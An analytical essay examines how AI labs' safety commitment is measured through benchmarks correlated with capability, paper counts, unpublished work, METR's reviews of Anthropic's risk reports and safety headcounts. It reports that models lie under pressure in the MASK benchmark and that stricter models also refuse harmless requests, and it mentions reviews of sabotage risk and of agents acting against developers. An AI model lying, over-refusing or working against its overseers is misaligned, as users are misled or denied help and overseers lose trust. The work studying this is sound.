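About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capabilities. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Results varied a lot within a topic. More capable models were better at recognizing what is ethical but behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. They were better at handling reworded or deliberately tricky questions, but no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

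A safety score can rise with capability because of how researchers calculate it. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

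A strong negative correlation, as with WMDP, means the problem gets worse as models improve. A lab can't raise such a score just by training a bigger model, so Ren and colleagues consider these benchmarks hard to use for safetywashing.

*Safetywashing* recommends that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capabilities and try to keep it low, and that labs claim safety progress only when safety has improved by more than capabilities alone would explain. It advises against trusting informal rules about how to use a benchmark. For example, one set of questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, is there mainly to check reading comprehension, and results on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, goes further and suggests leaving the properties that improve with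 scale to capabilities researchers.

I don't think a high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capabilities across models shows that safety research had no effect. If every lab adopts the same safety technique, all the models get safer, and the remaining differences between them may mostly reflect capability. The post notes that the correlations can change as models improve, and that a benchmark may correlate with capabilities because it measures the safety property badly. One reader also pointed out that if a score barely differs between models, labs can't use it much in advertising, however high the correlation.

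The study rated benchmarks rather than papers, so it can't settle which papers belong in a count. It also didn't cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. But one of the three causes of safetywashing it describes applies directly to paper counts. People tend to treat work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even when the same work from anyone else would be considered ordinary capabilities research. The other two causes are companies' public relations and researchers' wish to appeal to funders.

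### Later tests

Several of the same researchers followed their own advice by building a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to say something false, then asked them neutrally about the same facts to find out what they believed. They counted a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief, whether or not the belief was true. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, but bigger models would have looked more truthful on TruthfulQA.

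The 2024 results also hold reasonably well for newer models, though not in every detail. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

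Desai and colleagues were more critical of bias benchmarks than the 2024 study was, which had found most of them fairly independent of capabilities. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that labs report for a new model.

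Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. In one of their benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with a general knowledge test, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. That lower correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models. The 2024 study used 26 chat models, so its exact percentages deserve some caution too.

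R-Judge's headline score also has a flaw unrelated to capabilities. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Safety benchmarks can also conflict with each other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for common factors behind 192 models' responses to eight safety benchmarks. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

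### Recounting the 80 papers

The count can change substantially depending on where the boundary between safety and capabilities research is drawn. Removing the 31 papers on human feedback from the 80 in the IAPS dataset leaves 49.

| Category | Papers | Share of all 80 | Share without human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | – |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | 39% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | 20% |
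| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Five smaller categories | 11 | 14% | 22% |

Interpretability looks like the labs' main priority after the recount, even though they published nothing new between the two counts. IAPS attributes 12 of the interpretability papers to Anthropic, and those 12 papers rise from 15% of the total to 24%. The recount probably makes Anthropic look better relative to the other labs, though that depends on how many of the 31 removed papers were its own.

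The same exercise changes the 2026 conference count less. Removing its 457 papers on training methods for alignment would cut the total of 2,328 by 20% and raise interpretability's share of the papers from 28% to 35%.

Removing the whole category is too harsh, because it contains more than ordinary RLHF. It also includes work on debate, in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments so that a human judge can decide between them, and on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. IAPS considers debate too undeveloped to help current products and expects companies to favor techniques that become useful sooner. A lab that works on debate anyway is spending money on safety with little prospect of an early return, which suggests commitment. If half of the category's 31 papers were kept, the total would be 64.5 and interpretability's share would be 29%.

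The recount is also inconsistent, because other categories help products too. A lab that understands its models better can probably improve them faster. More robust models can do higher-stakes jobs, and testing a model for dangerous abilities often involves making it better at the tasks in the test. Removing every category with a commercial use would leave very few papers. The clearest exception is research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, with three papers in the dataset. IAPS thinks this research could make those systems less valuable.

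### The opposite complaint

Strauss and colleagues have almost the opposite worry. They accept that alignment and pre-release testing are safety research, but think labs do too much of them relative to research on what happens once people use the products. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, misinformation, persuasion and similar behavior, accuracy, copyright, and disclosure. The 4% of companies' generative AI papers mentioned earlier is 67 of 1,527, and the 6% for universities is 217 of 3,578.

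Nine of the companies' papers were about medicine, nine about finance and six about behavior such as persuasion. None of the behavioral papers, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. (All of these figures divide papers in proportion to their authors.)

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. The companies had 255 safety papers by the same method of counting, so if all 67 had been about safety, they would have made up 26% of that total. The true share is lower because many papers in these areas aren't about safety. Across companies and universities, only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were. A paper on a better model for financial forecasting could match the search without having anything to do with preventing harm.

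Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. The search terms for medicine included "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper about wrong diagnoses that used neither word might not have counted. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, but the gap is large enough that better search terms probably wouldn't close it.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk. Companies have the best data on how their products affect people, but a published study of harm could help someone sue them. Publishing one is therefore a fairly good signal of commitment, at least if the results are unflattering. A study showing that a chatbot gives doctors reliable advice is also research on a high-risk use, but it promotes the product too.

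### Useful safety work and commitment

Some argue that safety research which also improves the product is weak evidence of a lab's commitment, because the lab would do it anyway. Others argue that commercially useful safety work still counts, and that it would be strange to give a lab less credit because its customers benefit too.

The first position is mostly right, since commitment means being willing to give something up for safety. But the test should be whether the research pays for itself, not whether it helps the product. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on a safety project. If the project brings in $12 million of extra revenue, an uncommitted lab would fund it too. If it brings in $7 million, the lab has given up $3 million for safety, even though the product improved in both cases. Outsiders rarely know these figures, so they can't tell the two cases apart by reading the paper.

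When OpenAI started on RLHF in 2017, it had no chatbot to sell and many researchers expected the approach to fail, so the work was at least some evidence that the people there cared about alignment. After ChatGPT, any lab that wanted a competitive chatbot had a strong reason to do similar research. A count that weights a 2018 paper and a 2024 paper equally does not reflect this change.

The second position is right about safety but is little help in measuring commitment. A technique that prevents harm does so whatever the lab's motives, and a profitable safety technique is good news because even labs with no commitment will use it. RLHF papers therefore belong in a count of how much safety research a lab produces, but most of them are weak evidence of what the lab would do if safety became expensive.

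Correlations with capabilities also don't show whether a lab does safety work out of commitment to safety. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable, so it is a good target for safety research by the standard of Ren and colleagues. But a lab also has commercial reasons to work on it, since a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb brings bad publicity.

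The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is more informative. A lab that makes its model stricter will probably lose some business, so strictness can be a sacrifice. But it can also be a sign of clumsy training, and a lab that learned to make its model refuse only harmful requests would be safer without giving anything up.

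## Safety work that labs do not publish

Safety work that a company keeps internal does not add to its paper count, even if it makes the company's models much safer. Some labs are more secretive than others, and a lab may withhold a different share of its safety research than of its other research. Paper counts can therefore distort comparisons between labs as well as understate the totals. If every lab withheld the same fraction of all its research, the totals would still be too low, but the comparisons would be fair.

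### Why safety work stays internal

Publishing some safety research would help the people it is meant to stop. A paper on a filter for bioweapon requests, for example, might list phrasings that get past it, which attackers could then use. The two reasons for withholding safety-relevant information in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) are misuse and commercial sensitivity, for instance about computing power or training. Examples of work that a lab withheld for fear of misuse are hard to find, presumably because describing the work would reveal part of it.

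There is better evidence that labs withhold research from competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Employees also described papers being blocked or delayed because of what they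 would reveal about Gemini, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

It isn't clear how many safety papers these rules affected. Research on the safety of language models is generative AI research, so an embargo could easily cover it. Finke found a slight rise in the share of DeepMind's publications that were about safety, but also knew safety researchers there who seemed to have more trouble getting permission to publish. That is secondhand evidence from a few people, but it suggests the restrictions reached beyond capabilities research.

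Strauss and colleagues suggest that a lab may also hold back a study of harm from its product for fear of lawsuits. There seems to be no documented case of this, but legal advice is usually confidential, so few cases would be likely to become public.

Labs may also hold back findings because they are embarrassing. WIRED reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative results from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most counts of safety publications would have excluded this research anyway, but fear of misuse can't explain the reluctance to publish it, because data on lost jobs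 wouldn't help an attacker.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had earlier disputes with two people over research. Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for very capable AI, had reportedly run into problems over what he wanted to publish. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had berated a board member, Helen Toner, over a paper that criticized the company. That paper was CSET's study of costly signals.

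A lot of useful work never becomes a paper because writing papers takes time. A team that finds a flaw in a model can fix it and send its colleagues a chart. A paper also needs comparisons with other methods, a survey of earlier work and answers to reviewers. If a project takes two months and writing it up takes a third, a team that never writes up its work can finish 50% more projects.

Test results can be late for the same reason. In early April 2025 Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it had tested its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published one. DeepMind had evidently done some safety work that outsiders couldn't yet read about, whether because nobody had time to finish the report or because it wasn't a priority.

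### How secrecy changes the safety share

Suppose s is the true share of a lab's research projects that are about safety. The lab publishes a fraction p of its safety projects and a fraction q of its other projects. Published safety work is then sp of all its projects, and other published work is (1 − s)q. The share that outsiders observe is

observed share = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

The table applies this to two invented labs that each complete 1,000 projects.

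| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| True safety share (s) | 10% | 20% |
| Safety projects | 100 | 200 |
| Fraction of safety projects published (p) | 60% | 20% |
| Safety papers | 60 | 40 |
| Other projects | 900 | 800 |
| Fraction of other projects published (q) | 10% | 40% |
| Other papers | 90 | 320 |
| Observed safety share | 40% | 11% |

Lab B does twice as much safety research as Lab A, but it has fewer safety papers, and they make up a much smaller share of its published papers. Lab A looks like a safety lab partly because it publishes most of its safety work and partly because it publishes little else. Comparing shares instead of totals doesn't correct the ranking, since Lab A comes first on both.

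The formula is easier to work with in odds, meaning safety work divided by other work:

observed odds = s/(1 − s) × p/q

For Lab A this is 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, and for Lab B it is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The publication rates p and q affect the observed share only through their ratio. A lab that publishes 5% of its safety research and 5% of everything else has an accurate observed share, even though it is very secretive. When the rates differ, an observed share of 40% could correspond to a true share of 57% if p/q is 1/2, 18% if it is 3, or 10% if it is 6.

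To rank two labs, an outsider needs to know only roughly how much p/q differs between them. Lab A's observed odds are 5.3 times Lab B's, so Lab A has the higher safety share unless its p/q is more than 5.3 times Lab B's. In the example it is 12 times as high, so Lab B has the higher share. Rankings based on smaller gaps are easier to reverse. If one lab appears at 30% and another at 25%, a 29% difference in p/q is enough to reverse their order, and it would be surprising if two labs' policies differed by less than that.

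Delaying publication can also temporarily distort the safety share of a lab's papers. Suppose a lab publishes 5 safety papers and 10 other papers a month, and in January it starts holding back the other papers for six months. That year it publishes 60 of each, so its safety share rises from 33% to 50%. The next year the share falls back to 33%. Someone looking at the yearly figures would see interest in safety rise and then fall, even though the lab's research hadn't changed.

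A reader of Finke's count argued that the relevant measure is the share of work on frontier language models that is about safety, and that labs publish little of their work on these models. Finke asked whether filtering out research on other topics would help, or whether only non-public data could answer the question. Finke had never worked at a lab but would have expected outsiders to see at least the successful results after about six months. The reader thought only non-public data would be enough, because frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models, but added that many still publish commercially useful safety work.

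Finke's expectation fits a policy like DeepMind's if papers come out as soon as the embargo ends. But six months is the minimum wait, and one researcher can't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today, which suggests that some work might never come out. Successful results would also be an incomplete record of a lab's effort, since they leave out the time spent on safety methods that failed.

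The reader was probably right that published shares overstate how much of labs' frontier work is on safety. They do if labs are more willing to publish safety research than research on their best models. The overstatement is larger for labs that are more secretive about capabilities, so the shares can't be trusted to rank labs. Finke had also warned that the count's connection to what people really want to know was dubious.

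### Safe Superintelligence

A lab that publishes nothing has no observed safety share. For Safe Superintelligence (SSI), p and q were both zero as of August 2026, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Listing SSI's safety share as 0% would give it the same figure as a lab that had published hundreds of papers, none of them on safety. SSI's total of zero papers is accurate but equally uninformative, because it would be the same whether SSI spent all its time on safety or none.

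Most of the public information about SSI is about money. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 机器之心. Nvidia's stake, announced in July 2026, was worth $5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). Dina reported that SSI expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Globes reports that SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, but the company's current headcount doesn't seem to be public.

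SSI's statements are brief. Its founders said they would go straight to safe superintelligence without releasing other products first, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Sutskever said in July that the company had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so. This research could be a safety method, a capabilities method or both. 机器之心 reported that the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in early August that SSI intended to release its first model that month, so the plan to skip other products may have changed.

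A staff count can't settle the matter either, because SSI describes safety and capability as a single project. Suppose the company has a hypothetical 50 researchers. Someone who accepts its description would count all of them as safety staff (100%). Someone who counts only people whose main job is preventing harm might count four of the same 50 (8%), and someone who counts only members of a separate safety team might count none.

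Nvidia got rare access to SSI's research around the time it invested, according to 余. Its decision to put in $5 billion is some evidence that the research looked promising, though Nvidia also stood to gain a customer that had mostly used Google's chips. The decision is very weak evidence that the research would make AI safer, since Nvidia had little reason to check that.

SSI's silence about its research doesn't, by itself, indicate whether the lab is committed to safety. A committed lab might keep quiet to stop ideas for building very powerful AI from spreading, but an uncommitted lab might do the same to protect its investors.

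### System cards and risk reports

Labs release some information about safety work that never becomes a paper. A system card, which Google calls a model card, describes how the developer tested a particular model and what the tests found. A good system card can give outsiders a better idea of how a lab handles risks in its products than several papers on small research models.

System cards don't help much if they come out late. OpenAI published the one for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, as Fortune noted in its article on the missing Gemini card. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay in publishing the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Anyone who used the model in its first weeks had to take the company's word that it had done the tests. Labs also usually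 publish a system card only when they release a model, so a lab like SSI can go for years without being expected to publish one.

In a risk report, a lab argues that the risks from its models are acceptable and presents its evidence. Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions of its reports but has let METR read fuller versions. METR (2026) says that for a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that were left out of the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

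In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI was automating the company's research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes further evidence that Anthropic supplied privately, including results from internal monitoring and details of how it had followed up with survey participants.

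In the public version of its next report, from August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

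Anthropic's public statement was defensible because the figure, 1.97, was below 2, but most readers would probably have assumed it was lower and more certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders wouldn't have known how close the call was without a reviewer who had read both versions.

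### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

That review was part of a larger project in which METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project between August 12 and October 29, which is roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, but METR took no payment.

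METR's project was meant to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how much safety work Anthropic was doing. It is still a good test of whether outside review can make up for secrecy, because the evidence was about as sensitive as any that a lab holds.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

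Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

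METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and these weren't especially flattering to Anthropic, so it is less likely that the company used its redactions to hide bad news. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5 from the same evidence, and outsiders can't tell which interpretation is best.

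On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

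Redactions mattered much less in an earlier project. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This is probably because a rival gains little from learning how a lab's agents misbehaved but could gain a lot from learning exactly how the lab speeds up its research. If so, outside review should work better for safety research than it did for the acceleration question, at least where the safety work doesn't also improve the product.

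Outside review also depends on the lab's cooperation. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR wrote that its review practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. A lab could steer reviewers toward its best teams or withhold a damaging document. Employee-like access, which Anthropic announced for METR in October 2026, makes both harder because reviewers can look for information themselves, but a lab with something to hide is the least likely to grant it.

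### How much labs should publish

The main reason to publish safety research is that other labs can use it, including labs that would never have funded it. Suppose a lab serves 20% of all chatbot users and finds a way to prevent half of one kind of harm. The method prevents about 10% of that harm if only that lab uses it, and 50% if every lab does. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, which matters a great deal for a method that people might rely on with much more capable models.

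The case for secrecy is strongest for details that mainly help attackers. It is also reasonable to worry about research that would help rivals build more capable models sooner, because the extra speed could do more harm than the safety method prevents. Someone who thinks AI progress is already too fast may well be glad that Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. But withholding such research also protects the lab's profits, and a lab can make the same argument about almost anything.

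Labs can often publish part of the work. They could describe how a filter works and how often it fails while keeping the successful attacks private. Cybersecurity specialists already share general practices openly and details directly or in closed groups. Nuclear operators exchange information about equipment failures through industry bodies. If labs shared sensitive safety methods privately with each other, they would get much of the benefit of publication with less risk of misuse, although outsiders still couldn't count the work.

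A lab's reason for withholding safety work affects what the decision shows about its commitment. Keeping attack details private is almost no evidence either way, since committed and uncommitted labs would both do it. Withholding a safety method to keep it from competitors shows weak commitment, because it puts revenue ahead of safety. Hiding an unflattering result is worse, because users lose a warning they could have acted on. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and a lab can cite the risk of misuse in all of them.

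An evaluator with inside access could tell them apart, and could also report the safety share itself. METR has already looked at Anthropic's internal data on headcount and computing power, the sort of information needed to estimate how much of the company's effort goes to safety. Anthropic considers information about its computing power commercially sensitive, but rivals would learn very little from a percentage rounded to the nearest ten points. That percentage would be far better evidence of how Anthropic divides its effort than any count of its papers.

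## How safety staff are counted

Outsiders can try to count the people who work on safety at a lab. A headcount can include people whose work never becomes a paper, so secrecy about research affects it less than it affects a publication count. But anyone counting must decide where to find names, which jobs to include, how to count people who work on safety only part of the time, and what to divide the total by. Counts of OpenAI's safety staff since 2024 range from about 15 to about 200, and these decisions probably explain more of the gap than the company's growth does.

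### Finding the people

Labs rarely publish full staff lists, so people piece them together from team pages, profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, paper author lists, and company statements. Team pages go out of date and tend to show only some of the staff. Profiles cover more people, but job titles at AI labs are often vague. In early 2026 xAI advertised for a member of the technical staff focused on safety, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. If the person hired left "focused on safety" off their profile, it would look like any other engineer's.

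Author lists are good for finding researchers but omit most people who review user reports or maintain filters. They also omit everyone at a lab that doesn't publish, such as SSI.

Comparing two incomplete lists of safety staff gives an estimate of how many people are on neither. Suppose public profiles identify 60 safety staff at a lab, papers identify 40, and 24 people are on both lists. The profiles then include 24 of the 40 authors, or 60%. If they also include 60% of all safety staff, the lab has 60 / 0.6 = 100 safety staff, although the two lists contain only 76 people. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if people who write papers are more likely to keep a public profile, which seems probable.

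Companies know who works for them, but they choose who counts as safety staff and usually benefit from a high number. The most detailed statement about OpenAI came in May 2026, at the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people there work on safety, according to the news live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

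Job advertisements are easier to collect than staff names, but they are a poor substitute for them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied open roles at the leading labs and warned that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One posting can also lead to ten hires or none. If a lab lost five safety researchers and advertised for replacements, someone counting openings would think its safety team was expanding.

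### Which jobs count

Kolter's 200 people do several kinds of work. The safety systems team builds guardrails and runs tests, and the preparedness team handles OpenAI's framework for severe risks. The alignment team helps train models to follow human values. The model policy team writes the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Other teams investigate misuse. A count of alignment researchers alone would include a fraction of these people.

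The definition can change a lab's safety share several times over. The table shows an invented lab with 1,000 employees.

| Group added to the count | People in the group | Running total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and red-teaming | 30 | 30 | 3% |
| Content moderation | 50 | 80 | 8% |
| Security | 45 | 125 | 12.5% |
| Policy | 25 | 150 | 15% |

Each of the added groups could reasonably be counted or left out. Content moderators prevent harm, for example by finding users who try to make sexual images of children. But any large website needs moderators, so their number is weak evidence of how a lab would handle a dangerous model. The xAI job mentioned above included building models to detect "abuse, spam, and child safety" problems, so even a job on an AI safety team can consist largely of moderation.

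Security staff stop thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards. They also protect trade secrets, which a lab would pay for even if it had no interest in safety. Policy staff are the hardest to classify because they can include both people who write rules for the model and lobbyists who try to weaken safety laws. Counting the whole policy department could therefore give a lab credit for trying to weaken them.

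A narrow definition is usually better for estimating commitment because it leaves out most of the jobs that a lab would need anyway. To estimate how many people are working to prevent harm, a broad definition is better. Comparing one lab's broad count with another's narrow one is a mistake. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with "dozens" on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Comparing the xAI team with Kolter's 200 would exaggerate the difference, since that figure covers many other kinds of work.

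### Part-time work and the denominator

Many people work on safety for only part of the week. If ten engineers each spend a day a week testing safeguards, a count of everyone who does safety work includes all ten, while a count of dedicated safety staff includes none because safety isn't their main job. A count of full-time equivalents (FTEs) adds up the fractions of their time, which gives two. FTEs are the best measure of effort in principle, but outsiders can rarely find out how people divide their time, so published FTE figures are often based on guesses about who works on safety and how much time they spend on it.

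The safety share also depends on which employees are included in the total. Suppose 300 of the invented lab's 1,000 employees work in sales. Leaving them out raises the broad safety share from 15% to 21%. If the lab has 250 researchers, including the 30 people in the narrow count, the narrow safety share is 12% of researchers but 3% of all employees.

A lab's safety share depends partly on how many salespeople it employs, which makes labs difficult to compare. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's in early March 2026, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. As the labs fill these jobs, their safety shares will fall unless safety hiring keeps up, even if they move no one off safety work. Google's existing sales organization sells Gemini, so dividing by Google DeepMind's own staff makes its safety share look higher compared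 with the other two.

xAI's denominator has the opposite problem. It had hundreds of "AI tutors", who label the chatbot's answers to help improve it. Other labs tend to outsource this work, so their labelers don't appear on the payroll. And since xAI is now part of SpaceX, a careless count could end up dividing its safety staff by a total that includes rocket engineers.

### Olson's count of four labs

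In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of how many people at the leading AI labs work on safety. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

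Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and the term "safety role" as undefined, which makes the 3.4% hard to interpret. If Olson counted only alignment researchers and red-teamers, the labs may have several times as many people working on safety more broadly. If the count already includes moderators and policy staff, very few of those counted work on alignment. The denominator is 11,000, so including one overlooked department of 330 people would raise the share by three percentage points, nearly doubling it.

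Olson's broader point would hold even if the true number were three times as high, since about 90% of the labs' employees would still be doing something other than safety work. But the column also contrasts safety roles with the money the labs spend on making their systems more powerful. The share of staff in safety roles doesn't show how the labs divide their spending, because they spend heavily on computing power, which a headcount doesn't measure.

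An average over four companies also hides the differences between them. Mentat mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and objects that the combined figure makes the labs with the fewest look better. It isn't clear whether Olson's tally includes these two numbers. They match the report by Siddiqui and colleagues and Kolter's testimony, which came two months after the column. If they fit with the total of 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

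The share could also change quickly. Three days after the column appeared, there were reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so but kept 200 people on safety, the safety share would fall by almost half.

### McAleese's count of the field

Stephen McAleese tried to count everyone working on AI safety, including people at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. In 2025 he estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. He used a Gemini research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

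McAleese looked at the large labs' research agendas and publications and estimated how many people it would take to produce them. He counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He listed 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90, or about 15% of the technical total.

Estimating safety staff from a lab's publications has the same weakness as counting its papers. If a lab keeps half its safety research internal, the estimate will miss many of the people who did that research. Readers were surprised by how low McAleese's figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were, and he agreed that he might have underestimated them because the labs had grown quickly and many employees worked on safety only part of the time.

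Another complaint was that McAleese's list of governance organizations included DeepMind but not the other frontier labs. He agreed to add more of them. The list has 10 governance FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but no entry for Anthropic or xAI, and xAI isn't on the technical list either. A missing entry is easy to misread as a zero, but Anthropic almost certainly had policy staff.

Other errors make the count too high. One Cambridge research center is listed at 25 FTEs, but an employee there thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question. Apart Research, a nonprofit, is on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Removing the larger entry would lower the technical total by about 6%.

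One reader argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people who work on AI safety. The count probably leaves out university researchers who make models more robust but don't describe their work as AI safety. The reader expected such omissions to outweigh the overcounting, particularly in universities and Chinese institutes. McAleese accepted the distinction. It applies to labs too, since an engineer can work on safeguards without joining a team with "safety" in its name.

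Counts of OpenAI's safety staff depend heavily on how safety work is defined. In 2024 a former researcher said that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that departures had left about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

| Count | Whom it includes | Number at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman, before the departures | Staff focused on AGI safety | About 30 |
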